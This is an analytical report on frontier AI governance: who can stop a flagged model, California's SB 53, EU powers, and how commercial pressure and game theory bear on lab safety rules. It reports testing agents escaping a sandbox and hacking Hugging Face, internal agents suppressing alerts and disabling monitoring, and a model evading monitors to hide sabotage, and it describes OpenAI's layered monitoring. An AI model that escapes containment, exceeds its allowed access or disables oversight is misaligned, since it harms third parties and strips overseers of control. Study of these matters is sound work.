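| Drug approval | The FDA, not the drug company | A committee's vote, if the FDA asks for one | Votes and approvals are usually public | No | The FDA mostly followed the votes but asked for fewer |
| Shuttle boosters | The manager of the booster project | Damage found after a flight | Internal, and unknown to senior officials | No, because the same manager could waive it | Seven waivers in seven flights |
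| Fracking | A government regulator | A tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more | The regulator announced stops publicly | Yes, for at least 18 hours | The limit held |
| Pathogen research | The funding agency, with advice from HHS | An agency's judgement that work meets the definition | A short public list, later reworded | Only until the review is complete | Two projects allowed with changes, two refused in whole or part |

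NASA measured the damage to a thousandth of an inch and had calculated a maximum, but measurement alone didn't protect the shuttle. When the damage exceeded the maximum, the person responsible for the boosters decided what to do next. In Lancashire, pumping stopped after any tremor above the limit, without a new decision. Cuadrilla couldn't negotiate an exception for each tremor and had to persuade the government to change a published rule. Four cases are too few to prove which feature matters most, but this contrast suggests that a measured trigger needs both an automatic response and an outsider in charge of the limit.

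The weakest point in the drug and pathogen schemes was the decision about what to send for review. The FDA chose whether to consult its advisers, and the pathogen agencies chose which projects to refer, so both could avoid an unwelcome verdict by not requesting a review. An AI framework has the same weakness if it lets the developer choose when to call in outside testers.

Making objections public helped, but it didn't force a decision. The FDA approved Aduhelm despite its advisers' public vote against the drug, and then faced resignations and public criticism. At NASA, a record of the objections that reached senior officials might have been enough to stop the Challenger launch, if the Rogers Commission was right about what they would have done.

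A drawback of automatic stops is that false alarms trigger them too. An 18-hour pause for a tremor nobody felt was tolerable, but a rule that stopped an AI company's training for months on equally slight evidence would probably not last. The Basel rules for banks reduce this problem by making the penalty almost automatic only in the red zone.

The capability grades in AI frameworks have few of these protections. The developer usually makes the decision itself, the trigger is a judgement based on several tests, and there is no public list of waivers. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra is closer to the fracking rule, because OpenAI expects staff to pause work after a serious alarm unless they can quickly show that it is false. Work therefore stops by default, which never happened under the shuttle's constraint. But OpenAI's own staff decide whether the alarm is false, just as Mulloy ruled on his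 own constraint, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

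## Who can stop a flagged model?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people inside the company make the final decision on a flagged model. OpenAI's board has a committee that can delay a release, but it is not known to have blocked one that management wanted. California's law mostly holds developers to rules they wrote themselves. European law lets a regulator order a company to take a model off the market.

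### How a finding moves through OpenAI

If OpenAI's evaluators find that a new model can break into well-protected systems by itself, the finding goes to the Safety Advisory Group. This group of leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards the model needs. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, management can approve or reject the recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate has the final say. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

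OpenAI's evaluators work for the managers who decide what to do about their findings, whether or not the company has disbanded its Preparedness team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers a Financial Times report that it did so at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says its research leaders for cyber, biology and self-improvement all report to the head of safety systems.

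The board committee is the only body in this chain that doesn't answer to the chief executive. OpenAI made it independent in 2024, and Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that it could delay a release until the model met safety criteria. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety questions, not shareholders' financial interests. The group is more doubtful about the committee's power, writing that it "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including over releases.

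The power to review management's decisions is also weaker than the power to approve them in advance, because the committee has to learn of a problem in time and then choose to intervene. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems publicly explained the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee played any part.

OpenAI added earlier checks in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages:

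- In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sealed-off environments.
- In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work.
- In external deployment, OpenAI makes it available to customers.

A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, so there are two reviews before customers can use it. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. The first review matters most for a model that might misbehave on its own, because employees may connect it to the company's code and internal systems months before any customer sees it.

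OpenAI says only that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. This wording doesn't guarantee that either body will examine a particular model before it proceeds.

### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind?

Under the Anthropic policy that took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision together. Staff and outside experts advised them. Before going ahead with a model that needed stronger protections, the two had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can elect a majority of the directors, and its members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

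Neither Anthropic's board nor its trust had to approve individual models. The trust could in theory elect directors who would replace the chief executive, but this would take far longer than a typical launch. The arrangement therefore relied heavily on the Responsible Scaling Officer's willingness to disagree with the chief executive.

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its February 2025 framework said that "appropriate" governance bodies would approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. Its examples were the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. From these examples, outsiders can't tell which council would decide on a particular model or who could overrule that council.

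### Can anyone challenge management?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on this question and many others. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Companies were scored from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and a firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

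| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 75% |

The last row shows what a company could score by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap between that score and the median is largest for governance, at 55 percentage points. Companies have less excuse for this gap than for weak risk analysis, where the science is immature, because appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor doesn't require new research.

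Anthropic's narrow lead over OpenAI comes entirely from governance. On the average of the other three groups, OpenAI would lead by about 33 per cent to 29 per cent.

Few of the twelve companies had anyone whose job was to challenge management. On the criterion for a dedicated executive risk officer, Anthropic scored 75 per cent, three companies scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role, and the median was zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who could make the final decision on major steps such as pausing development, or veto them.

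The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. They don't show whether a company keeps its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The criteria come from an earlier framework by some of the same researchers, and SaferAI helped G42 write its policy. Other ratings, which consider more than the frameworks, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

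The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, compared eight companies' 2025 policies with the European Union's Code of Practice. It checked whether each company linked its danger levels to specific tests and safeguards, but it gave no scores and did not examine who makes the decisions. It found no clear link between the levels and particular tests at Anthropic or OpenAI, and found that xAI had not tied its numerical limits to any safeguards. It found no public framework for the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.AI, though Z.AI has since co-written the framework for open-weight models.

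Management has more power because no test result automatically leads to a safeguard. Somebody has to interpret each result, and in most of these companies nobody independent has a formal right to dispute the interpretation.

OpenAI has since given outside researchers from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal material, as it announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether training has encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

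The assessors can publish their findings, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, though not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. The assessors may make a bad decision harder to hide, but their role doesn't include approving releases.

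### How the Hugging Face attack escaped the rules

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI as saying that both had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". The agents escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Roughly 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the state of California.

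Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. It had already disclosed the attack when OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the models "rogue". In her view, they were doing a task OpenAI had set, with tools OpenAI had supplied and a faulty reward. But a framework has to deal with the danger either way, because Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether the models were disobeying OpenAI or following a badly designed goal.

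OpenAI graded GPT-5.6 Sol High, which required the company's main safeguards only before external release or large-scale internal use. The Critical grade requires them during development, but OpenAI had not yet given any model that grade. The High security standard did apply throughout, but whatever security was in place did not contain the agents.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy that the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, has a similar gap. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers models used internally only "in some cases". An unreleased model in a capability test could therefore fall outside the main protections of both documents.

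This gap is hard to close because a grade depends on test results. A developer has to run its most revealing tests before the grade can trigger any safeguards, and testers have to weaken the model's refusals to find out what an attacker could do. Testing can therefore be the most dangerous thing that happens to a model before launch, and a rule triggered by the grade takes effect too late to cover it.

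OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every frontier reinforcement learning run and evaluation, and to employees' use of its coding agent. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system in which probes check a model's internal activity for warning patterns, another model reviews suspicious cases, and an investigating agent can read the full record and alert a human.

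When OpenAI replayed the July attack through the new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, this was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A monitor like this would have given staff more than a day to stop the attack. However, OpenAI already knew about the attack, and a known attack is easier to detect than a new one.

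A real incident in September was a fairer test. A model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI has also made it easier to act on an alert. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works at the level of the computing infrastructure, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of containment.

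Monitoring still depends on the models not interfering with it. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The September alert shows that the system can catch an escape quickly, but if agents can suppress alerts, the absence of an alert is weaker evidence of safety.

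OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes beyond monitoring and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would require a decision before the dangerous activity takes place. But OpenAI was still writing the framework, and it described full safety cases as a goal.

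### What does California's law enforce?

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It leaves each developer to decide how capable a model must be before it needs safeguards, and how much risk is too much.

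*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policies. This is a sensible way to begin, since a detailed statute in this field would soon be out of date.

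California's law is harder to enforce against a company whose own rules are vague. A developer can be caught breaking a promise to halt at a particular test score, but probably not a promise to consider appropriate measures. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework. The law also gives the state no power to approve a model before its release.

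#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first known dispute under the law began in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) graded the model High for cybersecurity as a precaution. OpenAI said the grade activated "the associated safeguards" and described layers of protection designed to disrupt malicious users.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had left out another safeguard required for models rated High, protection against the model's own misbehaviour, which must be in place before large-scale internal use.

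OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It had intended to require this protection only for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's reading is somewhat reasonable, because a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to mount an attack nobody asked for. But the company gave this reading when it already had a model to release and had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It had treated uncertainty about the model's cyber ability as a reason for caution, but not uncertainty about the model's autonomy.

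If the autonomy condition was always part of the rule, OpenAI gave the model conditional permission; otherwise, OpenAI waived the rule without declaring it. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the complaint, so it remains an allegation.

#### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that they concern the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* grades models from Tier 1 to Tier 3 in four areas: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system cards for these models did not include these tiers.

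OpenAI repeated that it was confident in its compliance. It had graded the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach.

For cyber, the omission makes little difference, because Tier 3 has almost the same definition as Critical and a reader can work out Astra's tier. But the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category for loss of control. OpenAI puts a model in Tier 2 for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to hide sabotage. A published tier would have shown whether the company thought this was reliable enough to count.

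The complaint is therefore strongest on loss of control, but OpenAI's wording gives it a possible defence. The company promises to document the results of its risk assessments, but to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. A company's own rules are hard to enforce because the company also chose the exceptions.

### California's lawsuit over the July attack

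On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He used general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws don't depend on what OpenAI promised in its framework, so they can apply to a dangerous test that the framework didn't cover.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told Bonta's office of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing. Not all of these incidents are confirmed attacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

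OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, but OpenAI's response doesn't address the claim that it misled the public about its own testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses the company of promising strict controls and constant oversight.

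The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would pay about $200,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI. The more serious threats are an order to give up profits and an injunction that could force the company to change how it tests models. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The amendment would add a specific safeguard to the law, covering the stage where the July attack began.

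So far, general laws have done more to stop models than laws written for AI. The US government used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market in June, although the model had crossed no new threshold in Anthropic's policy. Such powers can work quickly, but developers can't easily predict when a government will use them.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on developers to write their own safety rules. Illinois adds an audit requirement, which addresses a weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in most companies' frameworks. An auditor can check whether a company followed its rules, but if those rules are weak, passing the audit wouldn't show that a model was safe.

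The European Union's AI Act applies stricter duties to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Crossing this threshold does not by itself bar a model from sale. Developers of models in this group must assess and reduce the risks, and they can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice.

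The Code lets developers choose their own danger thresholds, but its rules for setting them are stricter than California's. The thresholds must be clear and measurable, and the developer must explain why they keep risk acceptable and allow a margin for error. Few of the 2025 policies would have fully met this standard. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

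Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary, a power that California's law does not provide. The Commission can also demand information, run its own evaluation of the model and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not have to show that the developer broke its own framework, because the EU's AI Act imposes separate duties.

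A recall can't delete copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. It also would not have helped in July, when one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was not yet on the market.

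## How does commercial pressure act on the rules?

A company with a flagged model to sell can weaken its own rules by spending less time on tests, reading unclear results leniently, or changing the rules themselves. Rule changes have the best public evidence, because developers publish their frameworks and anyone can compare the versions. But commercial pressure doesn't always determine what a company does. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work that their competitors were free to continue.

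### Less time for tests

According to The Decoder, an AI news site, OpenAI faced reports in April 2025 that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that month, gives a technical reason for faster testing. Reasoning models can improve without a major new training run, so the company releases models more often and needs tests that keep up. The document describes a growing set of automated tests, with occasional "deep dives" by experts to check that the tests measure the right things.

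This is a reasonable answer for automated tests, since a shorter review isn't weaker if machines do the same work faster. But automation can't speed up every test. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took eight weeks, and OpenAI's experts let Astra work for 29 hours on a single attack. A review of a few days is too short for a trial like the first and leaves little time to repeat the second.

Suppose each day of expert testing has a 5 per cent chance of revealing a dangerous ability that a model has. Testers would find it about 95 per cent of the time if they had 60 days, but only about 30 per cent of the time if they had seven. After the shorter review, the company would usually have a clean report even though nobody had misread a result.

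The 2025 reports don't show that a rushed test gave any model the wrong grade, and they predate OpenAI's first release of a model graded High. By November 2026 the company was willing, at least in principle, to release models more slowly. ITHome reports that OpenAI expected delays because it was demanding stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. But testing time is still under pressure, since OpenAI released models graded High or Critical in July, September, October and November 2026.

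### Lenient readings of unclear results

OpenAI's rules can be read leniently. Its Frontier Governance Framework says that some tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but can't establish that it has. To establish that, OpenAI also considers expert opinion, attacks by human testers and outside evaluations. A low score can therefore do much to clear a model, but a high score only starts a discussion, in which a company in a hurry could explain the score away.

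There appears to be no documented case of a developer lowering a capability grade in this way for commercial reasons. The public record mostly shows the opposite, since OpenAI has repeatedly chosen the higher grade when it couldn't rule it out. However, a High or Critical grade no longer prevents a sale, so developers have less commercial reason to avoid one than they would under a ban.

Developers have been more lenient in other judgements. When critics complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended the release with a narrow reading of its rule. It also failed to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed the failure on underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and major training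 runs, which it considered the riskiest activities.

That underestimate was convenient, because monitoring is expensive. But an honest mistake would look the same from outside, and no public evidence shows that cost influenced the decision. An independent reviewer would have to see the test results and the internal discussion of them to find out whether it did.

### What the companies changed

Rule changes are easier to trace, although the text alone doesn't reveal the motive.

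| Subject | Earlier rule | Later rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release of dangerous models | December 2023: only if the model scores Medium or below after safeguards | April 2025: once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A judgement about safeguards replaces a maximum score |
| OpenAI: rivals' conduct | December 2023: no adjustment for rivals | April 2025: OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The required safeguards can depend on what competitors do |
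| OpenAI: persuasion | December 2023: a graded danger | April 2025: left to other company policies | A highly persuasive model gets no grade for it |
| Anthropic: pausing | Before February 2026: stop training past a threshold unless the model would be safe | February 2026: more flexible responses | Crossing a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to stop |

#### OpenAI's competitor clause

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its requirements when a rival has released, or is about to release, a comparable system. OpenAI's clause applies after the rival's release, and the company promises to meet four conditions before using it:

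- It will rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It will publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements.
- It will assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It will still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Outsiders can easily check only the public acknowledgement. OpenAI is not known to have made one, so it has apparently never used the clause. Google DeepMind's security rule similarly allows the company to match other developers' weaker protection.

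In the same update, OpenAI made some of its rules stricter, giving AI self-improvement its own category and promising separate reports on whether safeguards work. But some critics saw a commercial motive in the decision to stop grading persuasion. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that one had to wonder whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues", though his suspicion isn't evidence of how the company decided. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria, and planned to manage the risk by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

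#### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

The evidence of motive is better for Anthropic's change, because the company gave competition as a reason. Its earlier policy, as summarized by the news site Semafor, was to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that the model would be safe. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped this pledge. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

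A member of Anthropic's board wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens' song. A threshold fixed in advance is meant to bind a company in the same way, so it loses much of its purpose if it isn't binding.

Anthropic could reply that a company should withdraw a promise it no longer expects to keep. Openly weakening the policy was more honest than quietly ignoring it. The timing is awkward, though, because Anthropic was already training Claude Mythos Preview that month. No public evidence shows that this or any other model would have failed the old rule and passed the new one.

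Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since then but kept this reasoning. In version 3.4, it still rules out committing on its own to the stricter standard it recommends for the industry.

#### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Most of the text dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the company's models were beginning to reach levels that were hypothetical then. OpenAI appears not to have published the new version by early December, so it released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber under rules it had already decided to replace.

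The August announcement suggests that the new framework will be stricter about training. OpenAI said the framework would cover safeguards during training and deployment, and take more account of the environments models operate in. It did not say whether it would keep the competitor clause.

### The argument for relaxing when rivals do

The case for a competitor clause, and for dropping a lone promise to pause, has four steps:

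1. A rival has released, or will soon release, a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards.
2. If the careful developer holds its own model back, attackers can still use the rival's.
3. Meanwhile the careful developer loses customers, staff and influence to less careful companies.
4. Holding back therefore doesn't reduce the total risk, and may increase it.

The second step depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. The step is strongest when the rival's model is just as capable and available to the same people, and much weaker when that model is less capable, expensive or available only to vetted customers.

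*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), supports the third step. Amodei argues that a developer can start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its safety practices. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He believes this works best for the leading company, so Anthropic would lose some of its influence if it fell behind.

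But Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that relaxes its rules to stay ahead may gain influence over safety but leave everyone less time to work on it. The conclusion in the fourth step follows only if the influence outweighs the lost time and the added danger of another poorly protected model.

### Does a second dangerous model add any risk?

Even if a rival's dangerous model is already available, a second dangerous model can still help an attacker. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop 80 per cent of dangerous requests, and those on the second model, from a more careful developer, stop 99 per cent. If an attacker makes one such request to each model and the results are independent, the chance of getting help from at least one is 1 − 0.80 × 0.99, or about 21 per cent.

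If the careful developer relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 85 per cent, the attacker's chance rises by half, to 1 − 0.80 × 0.85, or 32 per cent. The developer would still be more protective than its rival, as OpenAI's fourth condition requires, but OpenAI would have to decide whether the increase was "meaningful".

The standard can also ratchet downwards. Another developer with a similar clause would now compare itself with safeguards that stop 80 and 85 per cent of requests, instead of 80 and 99. Each developer could justify weaker safeguards by pointing to what was already on the market, and the weakest release would gradually become everyone's reference point. None of OpenAI's four conditions requires it to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves.

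The company judging the rival's safeguards also gains from finding them weak, and it would have to judge them largely from outside. The fracking companies in Lancashire had to ask a government for a looser limit, but OpenAI's clause lets the company loosen its limits itself.

The argument also assumes that rivals would continue whatever the careful developer does, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's Race to the Top. If other companies copy good practices, some might copy restraint. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI admitted outside assessors in November, although on narrower terms. This is only modest evidence that rivals respond, because admitting a few researchers is a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a model.

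### Why would two companies both release?

A simple game shows how two companies can end up with a result neither wants. Each has a flagged model and must either hold it until the safeguards are ready or release it now. The invented numbers represent how good each outcome is for each company, taking into account sales, reputation and the consequences of an accident.

| | Rival holds | Rival releases |
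|---|---|---|
| **Company holds** | 6 each | Company 1, rival 8 |
| **Company releases** | Company 8, rival 1 | 3 each |

If the rival holds, the company gets 8 by releasing and 6 by holding. If the rival releases, the company gets 3 by releasing and 1 by holding. Releasing is better in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. The rival faces the same choice, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both release and get 3, although each would have got 6 if both had held.

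Suppose any company that releases early incurs a penalty of 3. Releasing alone then brings 8 − 3 = 5, less than the 6 from holding. Releasing alongside the rival brings 3 − 3 = 0, less than the 1 from holding. Holding is now the dominant strategy, so both companies get 6 and neither incurs the penalty.

Releasing gains a company 2 points whatever its rival does, so the expected penalty must exceed 2 to deter it. A fine of 6 is enough if the authorities catch half of all violations, because the expected penalty is then 3. If they catch only 30 per cent, it falls to 1.8, which is too little.

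The penalty must also apply to both companies. If only one faces it, that company holds and gets 1, while its rival releases and gets 8. Anthropic described this situation when it gave up its pledge to pause.

Companies that face this choice repeatedly have another reason to hold. Suppose each holds as long as the other does, but releases in every later round once the other has released. A company that releases first gains 2 points in that round and then loses 3 in every later one. Holding is worthwhile if the company values each round at least 40 per cent as much as the one before it. This gives some support to the objection that rivals respond, but only if each company can see what the other is doing.

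The numbers leave out the public, which bears much of the harm from an attack but gets little of the revenue. Two companies could both gain from releasing even when everyone else would be worse off. In that case, an agreement between the companies wouldn't help, and only an outside rule would change the result.

### The pauses of 2026

In the one-round game, neither company would hold back alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so several times in 2026.

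| Company and time | What it stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments, for about a month | Faulty environments |
| OpenAI, July | Research work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Break-ins by Claude models |
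| OpenAI, by mid-August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical grade |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model's escape onto the internet |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Security and alignment not yet good enough |

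Incidents explain most of these pauses better than grades do. A capability grade contributed to one of the six, OpenAI's in August, but the company also listed the Hugging Face attack as a separate cause. The grade also led to stricter security and monitoring for Astra. When OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it cited the model's behaviour in tests.

No law required any of these six pauses. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, but neither company attributed a training pause to California's safety law. The risk of lawsuits may still have influenced the companies, because a company whose agents have just broken into another business has good reason to prevent another break-in.

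#### How much did the pauses cost?

OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for the cost of its pauses. After the July attack it restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work one job at a time. Some jobs needed further changes before they could resume.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November 2026 to January 2027 to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. This delay is the most useful test of the game because the company did not attribute it to an accident. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had caused it.

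Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if its security or safety work isn't good enough by January. Smaller research projects continue, which should make up for some of the lost time.

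Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. It also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. New versions of Fable and Mythos came out on 9 November, ten days before the company listed its shares. The delay affected a model that customers were not yet waiting for, although Anthropic was also holding some newer models back from general release until its misuse filters improved.

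The best evidence that Anthropic delayed the training is the prospectus it filed on 26 October. In it, the company told investors that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

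The delay may have cost less than the game suggests. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. Some of the rise probably came from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day, but investors did not panic. Better security for the weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, so even a company that cared only about profit might have accepted a delay.

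According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. This is his own estimate, made after the fact. If it is roughly right, Anthropic gave up more in the months after it dropped its pledge to pause than the six weeks it announced in November.

These cases weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone. But each pause lasted weeks or a few months, and each company decided when to resume, so the cases don't show that a developer would permanently give up a dangerous model while a rival sold something similar.

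### Proposals to share the cost of restraint

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic adopted only the first step on its own. The other two need governments or competitors to act as well.

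Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluation. The Associated Press described the accord as voluntary. It may help companies see what their rivals are doing, but it adds no penalty for releasing early.

#### OpenAI's proposal for a common measure

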